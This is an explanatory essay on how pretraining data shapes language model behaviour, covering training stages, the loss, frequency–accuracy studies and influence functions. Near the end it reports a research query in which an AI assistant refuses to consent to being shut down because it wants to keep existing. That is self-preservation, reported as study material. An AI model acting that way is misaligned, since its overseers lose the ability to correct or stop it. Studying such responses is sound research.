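# How well pretraining data predicts what a language model will do

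## What does it mean to say that a model reproduces its training text?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which developers first train to predict an enormous body of existing text. An obvious way to forecast a model's behavior is to expect its output to be similar to that text. How accurate this forecast is depends a great deal on what "similar" means, and people who make the forecast have meant quite different things by the word.

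### The stages of training

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of over 250 studies, gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which might be split into six tokens, three of them for "preposterous". At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which generally contains between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

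Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the model passages from a corpus and adjust its parameters to slightly raise the probability it assigns to the actual next token. The corpus can be very large because the next token serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six open models, four of which were trained on 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material. About 10 trillion of the team's pretraining tokens were synthetic, meaning written by models. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it is given but has not been trained as an assistant.

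In midtraining, which comes next, the model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of documents. Midtraining used about 1.9 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model and 100 billion for the models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts at a task, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The *Olmo 3* reasoning models go through these three methods in that order, whereas the K2 team first trained five separate specialists by reinforcement learning, merged them into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning.

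The text-prediction stages take most of the time. Ettinger and colleagues report that these stages took about 47 days for their 32-billion-parameter model, and post-training about 9, although days of computing are a poor measure of influence on behaviour. The stages have also become less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining, and *K2-Horizon* describes adding records of AI agents at work in the same stage. Anyone forecasting behaviour from the training text therefore has to specify whether that text includes documents that developers added specifically to shape an assistant.

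### What the loss rewards

The case for expecting a match between model and text starts from the quantity that pretraining minimises, the cross-entropy loss. Take one context, and let p(x) be the share of cases in which token x follows it in the text. These shares, over all contexts, make up the training distribution. Let q(x) be the probability that the model gives to x. Each time x occurs, the model incurs a cost of −ln q(x), which is zero if the model was certain of x and grows without limit as q(x) approaches zero. The average cost is

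H(p,q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + KL(p||q).

The first term, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. Training cannot change it. The second, KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)], is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. It is never negative, because ln z ≤ z − 1 for any positive number z, with equality only at z = 1. Substituting z = q(x)/p(x), multiplying by p(x) and summing over the tokens that occur in the text gives −KL(p||q) ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x). Over those tokens, p sums to one and q to at most one, so the right-hand side is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if q(x) = p(x) for every token, so the loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the text's.

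Suppose that "heads" follows a certain context 70% of the time and "tails" 30%. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats (units based on natural logarithms). At 50% the loss is 0.693. At 99% it rises to about 1.39, because the loss is 4.6 nats every time "tails" appears. The models at 70% and 99% would both guess "heads" and be right equally often, but their losses differ sharply. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true. If 70% of writers repeat a misconception in some context, the model with the lowest loss repeats it 70% of the time.

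The text a user sees also depends on how the program picks tokens. A program that always picks the most likely token will print "heads" every time, even with a perfectly fitted model.

### Where the text gives no answer

This argument covers only contexts that occur in the text often enough to have frequencies, and most contexts in use do not. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) compared the Pile, a public corpus of 334 billion tokens, with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after its collection date. In the newer writing, 98% of ten-token sequences did not appear in the Pile, and the longest match at each position averaged 4.74 tokens. Output from Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, was somewhat less original, with 93% of its ten-token sequences new, or 69% when the program always took the most likely token. *How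 much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) had found that sequences of more than six words generated by older, smaller models were almost always new. Corpora have since grown about 65-fold, but each token added to a sequence multiplies the number of possible sequences, so the typical match should be only a little longer, and a user's two-paragraph question is, for practical purposes, always new.

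In such a context the model still outputs probabilities, but the loss barely constrains them. Each term of the KL divergence is weighted by p, so a context with probability zero contributes nothing, whatever the model outputs. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) illustrated this in *Position* with a toy language. They trained a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: they contain equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model openings such as "abaa", which break the second rule and so never occur in the data, and checked whether its completions still made the numbers of a's and b's equal. They did in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. Two other models, trained with extra examples meant to encourage or prevent this behaviour,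 reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings but completed the rule-breaking openings very differently.

Those two models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. It does show that a perfect fit to the training text does not determine how a model behaves outside that text. The loss does not explain the 43.7%, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The problem remains even if every context has some small probability. In a simplified mathematical setting, they proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to the training distribution, measured by KL divergence, and still be unable to learn a task from examples in a long enough prompt.

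### The dataset as the "it"

James Betker, then at OpenAI, took the opposite view in a well-known blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, published on 10 June 2023. He had trained many generative models and was struck by how similar they turned out. He wrote that, given enough parameters and training time, nearly every model trained on the same dataset converges to the same point. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and not by its architecture, settings or optimiser. On this view, the names ChatGPT, Bard and Claude refer to datasets.

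The post reports an impression from practice and gives no measurements. Its examples are image generators rather than language models, with different designs that end up producing the same pictures. Betker also wrote of the dataset in general, without singling out pretraining text. For a finished assistant, that dataset could well include the example responses used in post-training, so the post supports forecasts from the pretraining corpus alone less than its readers may suppose.

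Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) ran the closest controlled test in *LLMs on the Line*. For more than 6,000 snapshots of models at various points in training, they plotted loss on general text against loss on benchmark questions. Snapshots of one model fell along a curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, moved it only slightly. Changing the model size or optimiser settings had almost no effect. The researchers infer that two models with the same data and a similar training loss will perform very similarly on the benchmarks.

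This supports Betker and is compatible with the toy language. The loss does not force two architectures to generalise alike, but those in common use seem to have similar biases, so the data account for most of the difference between models that use them. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured average loss on the correct answers to test questions, and the models they trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters. Average losses cannot settle whether the result extends to how a large assistant behaves.

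### The frequency, exposure and repertoire claims

In a post, Betker observes that models pick up the frequencies of their data and concludes that data determine behaviour. Those are different claims, and people often make a third alongside them.

The frequency claim is that a model's outputs occur about as often as they do in its training text. This follows from the training loss when the text covers the context well and outputs are sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tests the claim directly by comparing models' probabilities with counts from their own training corpora, for sequences of up to five words. Longer sequences occur too rarely for useful counts, so researchers test calibration instead, meaning that about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence should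 be correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model should be calibrated. If it were right only 60% of the time at 70% confidence, simply lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is available. It is plausible, but still an assumption, that pretraining finds every such improvement.

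To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Models that reasoned step by step first were not, and neither were post-trained models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also attributes a loss of calibration to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Calibration is a weaker condition than matching the text, though. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model that spreads its probability evenly over all strings passes the paper's calibration test, even though it has learned nothing about language. A base model would count against the frequency claim if it gave "heads"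 a 99% probability in a context that appears thousands of times in the corpus and is followed by "heads" 70% of the time.

The exposure claim is that a model is better at what it has seen more often. The loss supports this claim about competence only indirectly, because what recurs is easier to estimate. Kalai and colleagues derive a version for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be guessed from a pattern. In their version, if 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exposure claim would be weaker if models did as well on rare material as on common material of equal difficulty, or if adding documents on a subject did not change accuracy on it.

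The repertoire claim is the broadest. It holds that whatever a model does, it draws from behaviour already present in its training text, whether of real people, fictional characters or machines. The view that an AI assistant is a character learned from text builds on this claim. A behaviour would count against the claim if a finished model showed it reliably, no document displayed it, and the base model gave it almost no probability. This is hard to establish, because defenders can always reply that the model has recombined things that do occur in the text. Unless they specify in advance which combinations the text makes unlikely, no behaviour could count against the claim.

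Any of these claims can be false while another is true. An assistant that post-training has taught to answer "heads" every time is a counterexample to the frequency claim but not to the repertoire claim. A base model that repeats an error common in its training data supports the frequency claim, and shows that extensive exposure can make a model reliably wrong.

### What a useful forecast requires

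The training text is useful as a predictor only if someone states the prediction beforehand. A corpus of 22 trillion tokens contains a precedent for almost anything, so finding one after the event proves little. The prediction should also beat a simple baseline. Anyone could predict, without studying the corpus, that a new assistant will write grammatical English or behave much as its predecessor did. Finally, the prediction has to hold under conditions the forecaster has not seen, such as new tasks, unusual prompts or a further round of training.

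How well a model's behavior can be predicted also depends on how fine-grained the prediction is. Chang and Bergen observed that, for the models of 2023, average benchmark scores were fairly consistent for a given size and architecture, but responses to particular inputs were not. Developers now rely heavily on forecasts of averages. The K2 team, for example, chose its mixture of pretraining data based on the benchmark scores it predicted for full-scale training.

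A recent experiment on word counts meets some of these conditions and fails another. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared the word frequencies of a corpus with those of a benchmark, which requires no trained model. On each of eight benchmarks, ranking three corpora by how closely they matched the benchmark correctly ranked the accuracy of the models trained on them. The researchers then filtered one corpus in steps to bring its vocabulary closer to that of seven benchmarks, and trained models on equal amounts of text from each version. Accuracy on those seven rose almost linearly as the match improved, by about 14 percentage points for each bit by which cross-entropy fell (a correlation of −0.997, though over only five versions of the corpus). Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend. Most of the tests had a model choose the answer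 with the highest probability, which is about as close to the pretraining task as a test can be.

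## How closely do accuracy and errors follow how often something appears in the text?

To test the exposure claim, researchers have mostly taken a model whose training corpus is public, counted how often the material in each test question appears in that corpus, and checked whether the model does better on questions with higher counts. The early studies used models far weaker than today's, so their accuracy figures are out of date. Later studies still use the same methods, and still have to address the objection that common things may simply be easier.

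### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave arithmetic questions to three open models trained on the Pile, the largest of which was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. In a typical question, such as "What is 23 times 18?", the first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. The prompt usually included a few solved examples. For each first number, the researchers averaged the model's accuracy over all the second numbers. They then compared accuracy for the 10% of first numbers that appear most often in the Pile with accuracy for the 10% that appear least often.

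With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most common numbers than on the rarest. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarest of these numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data, yet GPT-J was more than 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well on both.

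That argument is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 or 20 is easier than multiplying by 83, regardless of what one has read. The researchers make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may have missed other explanations. They also tested converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight solved examples, GPT-J reached 99.6% accuracy, and the gap between common and rare numbers disappeared. Either the model had learned a rule that works for any number, or the task was too easy to show a difference.

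### Factual questions and the documents behind them

Facts make a cleaner test because a model can't work out a poet's birthplace from a rule. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took questions from two quiz collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted the documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. These counts are a rough measure of how often a fact appears. The researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

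The relationship was still strong. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its corpus held around ten documents mentioning both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when it held around 10,000. Counts of documents that mention only the subject or only the answer predicted accuracy less well. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, those simpler counts had no relation to accuracy. A forecaster therefore has to count something close to the fact itself, not just mentions of the topic.

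The number of relevant documents explains only part of a model's accuracy, which also depends on the model's size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which was trained on the same corpus. Extrapolating from the BLOOM family, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is over five million times the size of the largest model they measured, so the estimate mainly shows how slowly BLOOM models improved on rare facts as they got larger.

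The researchers also counted the documents supporting each TriviaQA question in five corpora collected by different groups, and the rank correlations between corpora were 0.87 to 0.97. Forecasters can therefore use counts from a public corpus when a developer keeps its own secret. But the counts predict accuracy much less well once a model can look things up. When the researchers added three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search to the prompt, accuracy rose most on questions with few supporting documents, which largely removed the model's weakness on them.

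### Are rare questions simply harder?

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on questions about rare facts because the questions themselves are awkward. Human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the corpus, and so did models when the prompt contained the right paragraph, probably because rare questions tend to be simple and the articles about them short. These results rule out awkward questions as the explanation. Rare facts might still be harder to memorise for some other reason, such as unfamiliar names, and only changing the training text can test that.

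The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the deletion made little difference there.

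This is good evidence that models learn these facts from these documents, but it has two weaknesses. The deletion removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also had that much less training and was slightly worse in general. A general decline would show up mostly on the common questions, since those were the ones the first model could answer. The experiment also reduced the counts to zero, so it shows that the documents matter but not that going from 100 documents to 1,000 produces the improvement in the correlational curve.

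Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, changed how often masculine and feminine pronouns appeared in the training data while keeping the amount of training the same. Pythia is a suite of 16 open models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team saved 154 snapshots of each model and can reproduce the exact order of its training data. For four of the models, they went back to a snapshot and repeated the last 7% of training on the same text, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They then measured how often each model preferred the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation. The preference fell in all four models and reversed in the largest, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The test used the same occupations and sentences before and after, so difficulty cannot explain the shift. However, the experiment measured an association, not whether the model gets facts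 right.

In the most gradual intervention, Kim and colleagues filtered a corpus to bring its vocabulary closer to that of a set of benchmarks, and accuracy rose as the match improved. When they repeated the experiment on a second corpus, FineWeb-Edu, accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points per bit of improvement in the match, compared with 14 in the first. Most of the gain in FineWeb-Edu came from discarding the worst-matching fifth of the documents. The effect had the same direction in both corpora, but its size differed too much for the first result to predict the second precisely.

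Copies of the test questions in the training text could have produced the same pattern, but they account for little of the advantage from filtering. Kim and colleagues searched samples of their corpora for 13-word sequences from twelve benchmarks and found matches for fewer than 0.3% of the questions in nine of the benchmarks. They also removed the documents with matches from one corpus, filtered it again and trained a new model. The advantage over a random selection of documents fell from 4.13 points to 3.40.

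The four corpora already contained nearly every word in the benchmarks but differed in how often each word appeared, so the comparison tests the effect of frequency, not of whether a word appeared at all. Word counts ignore syntax and the way facts combine words, and they failed to rank the corpora correctly on tests of grammar, mathematics and languages other than English. The frequency of a number helped to predict which multiplications GPT-J got right, but the word counts of a corpus do not predict how good at mathematics a model trained on it will be.

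### When the correlation appears

Biderman and colleagues also used the snapshots to find when frequency starts to matter. They repeated the arithmetic and TriviaQA tests at several points in training, each time counting only the text the model had been trained on so far. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a correlation between frequency and accuracy appeared after about 65,000 training steps, or 45% of the way through. In smaller models it was largely absent. Models below a billion parameters did badly on arithmetic even late in training, however common the numbers were. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers widened as training went on.

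Accuracy therefore follows frequency only when a model has learned the common cases but can't yet handle the rare ones. If it gets everything wrong or everything right, its accuracy won't correlate with frequency. This makes the accuracy gap between common and rare cases in older models a poor guide to current ones. A model that multiplies any two-digit numbers correctly has no gap, even if it learned from the same text as a model with a gap of 70 points.

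### Facts that appear only once

The quiz results concern models that lose much of the information in their training text. Kalai and colleagues, whose birthday example came up earlier, derived a minimum error rate that holds even for a base model that retains all of that information. Their argument is based mainly on an estimate dating back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good.

Suppose a text mentions birthdays N times, and each mention is an independent draw in which person i comes up with probability π(i). The expected number of people who are mentioned exactly once is

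Σ N π(i) [1 − π(i)]^(N−1).

Dividing by N gives Σ π(i) [1 − π(i)]^(N−1), which is also the probability that a new mention will be of someone who did not appear in N − 1 earlier ones. The share of mentions that are of people mentioned only once therefore estimates how often the next question will be about someone the model has never read about. If 200 of 1,000 mentions are of people who appear nowhere else, that share is 20%. With 365 equally likely dates, a guess at the birthday of someone not in the text is wrong 364 times in 365, so a model that always answers will be wrong about 19.9% of the time, even if it remembers every birthday in the text.

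Facts seen once are thus not the ones that the model must get wrong. They only indicate how many facts the text has missed. A forecaster can calculate the minimum from the corpus, without a model, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so that knowing other birthdays does not help with a new one.
- Questions come up in the same proportions as mentions in the text, and the text itself is correct.
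- The number of mentions is large, because the exact theorem includes correction terms that shrink as it grows.
- The model is calibrated, in the weak sense described earlier.

Calibration matters because a model could avoid every error by replying "I don't know". A base model that did this much more often than the writers of its training text would fit that text poorly. Developers can teach a model to decline to answer during post-training, but this often damages calibration, so the bound does not apply to finished assistants.

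For base models, how often something appears in the text sets only a minimum error rate, and the actual rate is usually well above it. BLOOM got about three-quarters of TriviaQA questions wrong when its pretraining data contained around ten relevant documents, although one good document would have been enough for a model with perfect memory.

### Probability in tasks that have nothing to do with it

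Arithmetic and quiz questions may differ in difficulty as well as in how often they appear in the text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for tasks in which a single mechanical procedure works equally well on every item, so that probability should make no difference. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-word prediction.) They still expected accuracy to depend on three probabilities, because next-word prediction had shaped the models: how common the task is in Internet text, how probable the correct answer is as a piece of writing, and, to a lesser degree, how probable the input is. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

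One of the tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on Internet forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. In rot-13, "Well" becomes "Jryy". Decoding means counting back 13 places from each letter, continuing from Z after reaching A, so J becomes W. A shift of 12 is no harder, but it is over 100 times rarer in Internet text. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in both ciphers. GPT-4 decoded the rot-13 version perfectly, but for the shift of 12 it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

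The wrong answer is fluent English and starts with the right letter. To test whether models tend to produce probable sentences in general, the researchers kept the cipher fixed at rot-13 and varied the message. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then those same words were put out of order. Shifting each letter back 13 places is equally easy in all three versions. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

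McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Choosing the most probable output for a given input amounts to maximising

P(input | output) × P(output),

where the second factor is how probable the output is as a piece of text, whatever the input. If a model had mastered the cipher, P(input | output) would be zero for every sentence but the right one, and the second factor would not matter. A model with only a partial grasp of the cipher is left with several candidates. Suppose that, by its estimate, the coded message is ten times as likely to come from the correct sentence as from a rival, but that the rival is a hundred times as common in ordinary text. The odds on the correct sentence are then 10 × 1/100, or one to ten, and the model picks the rival. If further training raises the first ratio from ten to 10,000, the odds become a hundred to one in favour of the correct sentence. The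 researchers do not claim that a model performs this calculation, only that its errors should look as if it did.

The other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence, and 53% of the time when the answer was improbable. It correctly translated 42% of sentences into standard Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare variant. The probability of the input mattered less. When encoding sentences in rot-13, GPT-4 got 21% of the probable ones right and 11% of the improbable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

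These experiments control for difficulty better than the early counts do, because the procedure is the same for every item. They don't vary the training data, so they can't show that more exposure to the shift of 12 would have fixed the problem. McCoy and colleagues also chose tasks on which they expected models to fail, and they claim only that some cases are harder than others, not that any are impossible. Their account does predict the kind of errors as well as the number. For example, when GPT-4 decoded a sentence about someone called Annathon, it wrote the more common name "Annabeth".

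### The follow-up on o1

The probability of the answer still made a large difference to the accuracy of o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran some of the same tests on the September 2024 preview version. It often did better than the older models, but its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

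Task frequency mattered much less. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare variants as on common ones, partly because it made so few mistakes on either. The researchers therefore made two of the tests harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was also better at decoding rot-13 than a shift of 12, unless the hidden message was a highly probable sentence.

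The number of tokens o1 used was also a sign of difficulty. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports how many tokens it takes, and o1 tended to use more when the correct answer was improbable. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters. In three of the five pairs of tasks, though, o1 used hardly any more tokens on the rare variant than on the common one.

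These results fit the Bayesian account well. Better reasoning reduces uncertainty about what the input implies, and the general probability of an answer matters only where uncertainty remains. McCoy and colleagues could not see where in o1's reasoning the effect arises. They suggest that the model may tend towards probable wording as it writes, or may favour lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. They propose letting a model run code as a possible remedy, since how common a message is does not affect a program that counts back 12 letters. Many generations of models have come out since o1-preview, so its error rates don't show what current reasoning models get wrong. If a newer model decodes every message correctly, researchers will have to look for the effect in the length of its reasoning instead.

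### Reading frequencies back out of a model

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for effects of exposure inside the model as well as in its answers. They studied GPT-J and two OLMo models, all trained on public data. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. For some relations, such as that between a country and its capital, one simple formula (multiply by a fixed matrix, then add a fixed list) turns the numbers for "France" into numbers close to those from which the model produces "Paris". The same formula works for other countries. The researchers tested each formula by using it to edit the model's numbers for one subject so that the model would give the answer for another. The share of successful edits measures how well the formula describes what the model does.

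This share had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers of a relation appeared together in training, so frequency accounts for about two-thirds of its variation. The correlation with accuracy in OLMo-7B was lower, at 0.74, leaving nearly half of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Formulas worked almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether a model reached that number early or late in training. Biderman and colleagues had similarly found that a passage's place in the training order had little effect on whether a model memorised it word for word.

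In one exception, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. A forecast based on counts alone would have been far too low. The formula for the relation between star and constellation worked only 44% of the time, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts.

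The researchers then did the reverse, estimating a term's frequency in the corpus from measurements of the model. For answer terms, such as "The Beatles" in a question about John Lennon's band, about 70% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. That share was about 30 percentage points lower when they used only the model's accuracy and its confidence in the right answer. A method fitted to OLMo also worked on GPT-J, whose data it had not used, with 65% of its estimates within a factor of ten. When the method was fitted to GPT-J and applied to OLMo, only 49% were, compared with 41% for guessing the average.

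The method was much less accurate at estimating how often a subject and its answer appear together, the count that best predicts whether a model knows a fact. Those estimates were barely better than guessing the average. Individual estimates for single terms could also be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the method estimated 5,826 when the researchers used the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 when they used the same fact about Prince Harry.

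## What does tracing outputs back to training documents show?

Counts show how accuracy varies over many questions, but not which documents a particular answer depends on. To find those documents, some researchers search the corpus for text that matches the output. Others estimate how likely the model would have been to give the same answer if a certain document had been missing from its training data. The two methods often identify different documents.

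### Searching for exact matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that searches trillions of tokens of training text for word-for-word matches with a model's output. It finds the longest matching stretches and retrieves the documents that contain them. To search quickly, it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool then ranks the retrieved documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores them by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words.

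A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model got its wording from that document, since thousands of others may contain the same phrase. Small changes to the text also make its source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code snippets with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each renamed variable interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many documents share.

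When models reason about a question, exact matches are also scarce in the final decision, where they would be most informative. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the OLMoTrace method to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data in any language. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself, partly because decisions take far fewer words than the reasoning before them. A search for copied text would therefore reveal almost nothing about why the model reached a verdict.

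### From the counterfactual to a formula

The direct way to measure how a document affected a model's output is to delete the document, train the model again and compare the two models. This is impractical for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the difference using a single trained model.

Let θ be the model's parameters and L(z, θ) its loss on document z. Suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over N documents. Now give document z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become θ*(ε), which minimise

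(1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At a minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter) is zero:

(1/N) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H (dθ*/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures curvature, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. One more document hardly moves the parameters in directions where the loss rises sharply, because moving them would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus too much, but it moves them a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

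The last step goes from parameters to outputs. Let f(θ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a certain response after a certain prompt, which researchers call the query. By the chain rule,

df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The formula multiplies the query's gradient, the inverse of the curvature matrix and the document's gradient. Deleting a document from the corpus corresponds to setting ε = −1/N.

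The coin example from earlier shows that the estimate can be very accurate. In that example, 70 of 100 documents read "heads" and 30 read "tails", and the model has one parameter, the log-odds of "heads". The gradient of the query "heads" is 0.3, the curvature is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the gradient of the loss on a "heads" document is −0.3. The formula predicts that deleting one "heads" document will change the log probability of "heads" by −0.00429. Retraining without that document would lower the probability from 70% to 69/99, which is a change of −0.00434 in log probability.

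### What changes in a large model

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H has about 2.7 × 10^21 entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible at that size with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent, which leaves one smaller matrix per layer, and builds each of these from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this means inverting two matrices with 10,000 rows each instead of one with 100 million rows. A final step corrects the scale of the result.

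The derivation also assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters. Real training runs stop earlier, and many different settings of a large network fit the data about equally well, so H may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a related matrix that always has one. With this matrix, the formula estimates how the finished model would change if it were adjusted slightly to fit the document better, with a penalty for changing its other outputs or its parameters. It no longer estimates the result of retraining without the document. The researchers checked their estimates against the effect of this adjustment, and they acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks.

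Even the approximate calculation requires a gradient for every candidate document. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues note in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that ranking a whole pretraining corpus for one query takes about as much computing as pretraining. Both teams therefore scored only a sample of the corpus.

### More abstract connections in larger models

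Grosse and colleagues, who worked mainly at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For most queries, they scanned at least 10 million 512-token passages. In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying it would like to go on existing and learning.

For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short runs of words with this response but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America and another about a coalition crisis in Israel, and both contained words such as "existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, does not want the crew to leave. The next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These passages share few words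 with the response, but they are about wanting to go on living or not be left alone.

The same shift appeared in other kinds of query. When the response solved a word problem about a girl selling hair clips, an influential passage for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips that hold up a lift. For the largest model, the two most influential passages were a solution to a trigonometry problem and a worked calculation of an average. The influential passages differed less between models for simple factual queries. For a query about how economists measure inflation, passages naming the Consumer Price Index ranked highly for both models.

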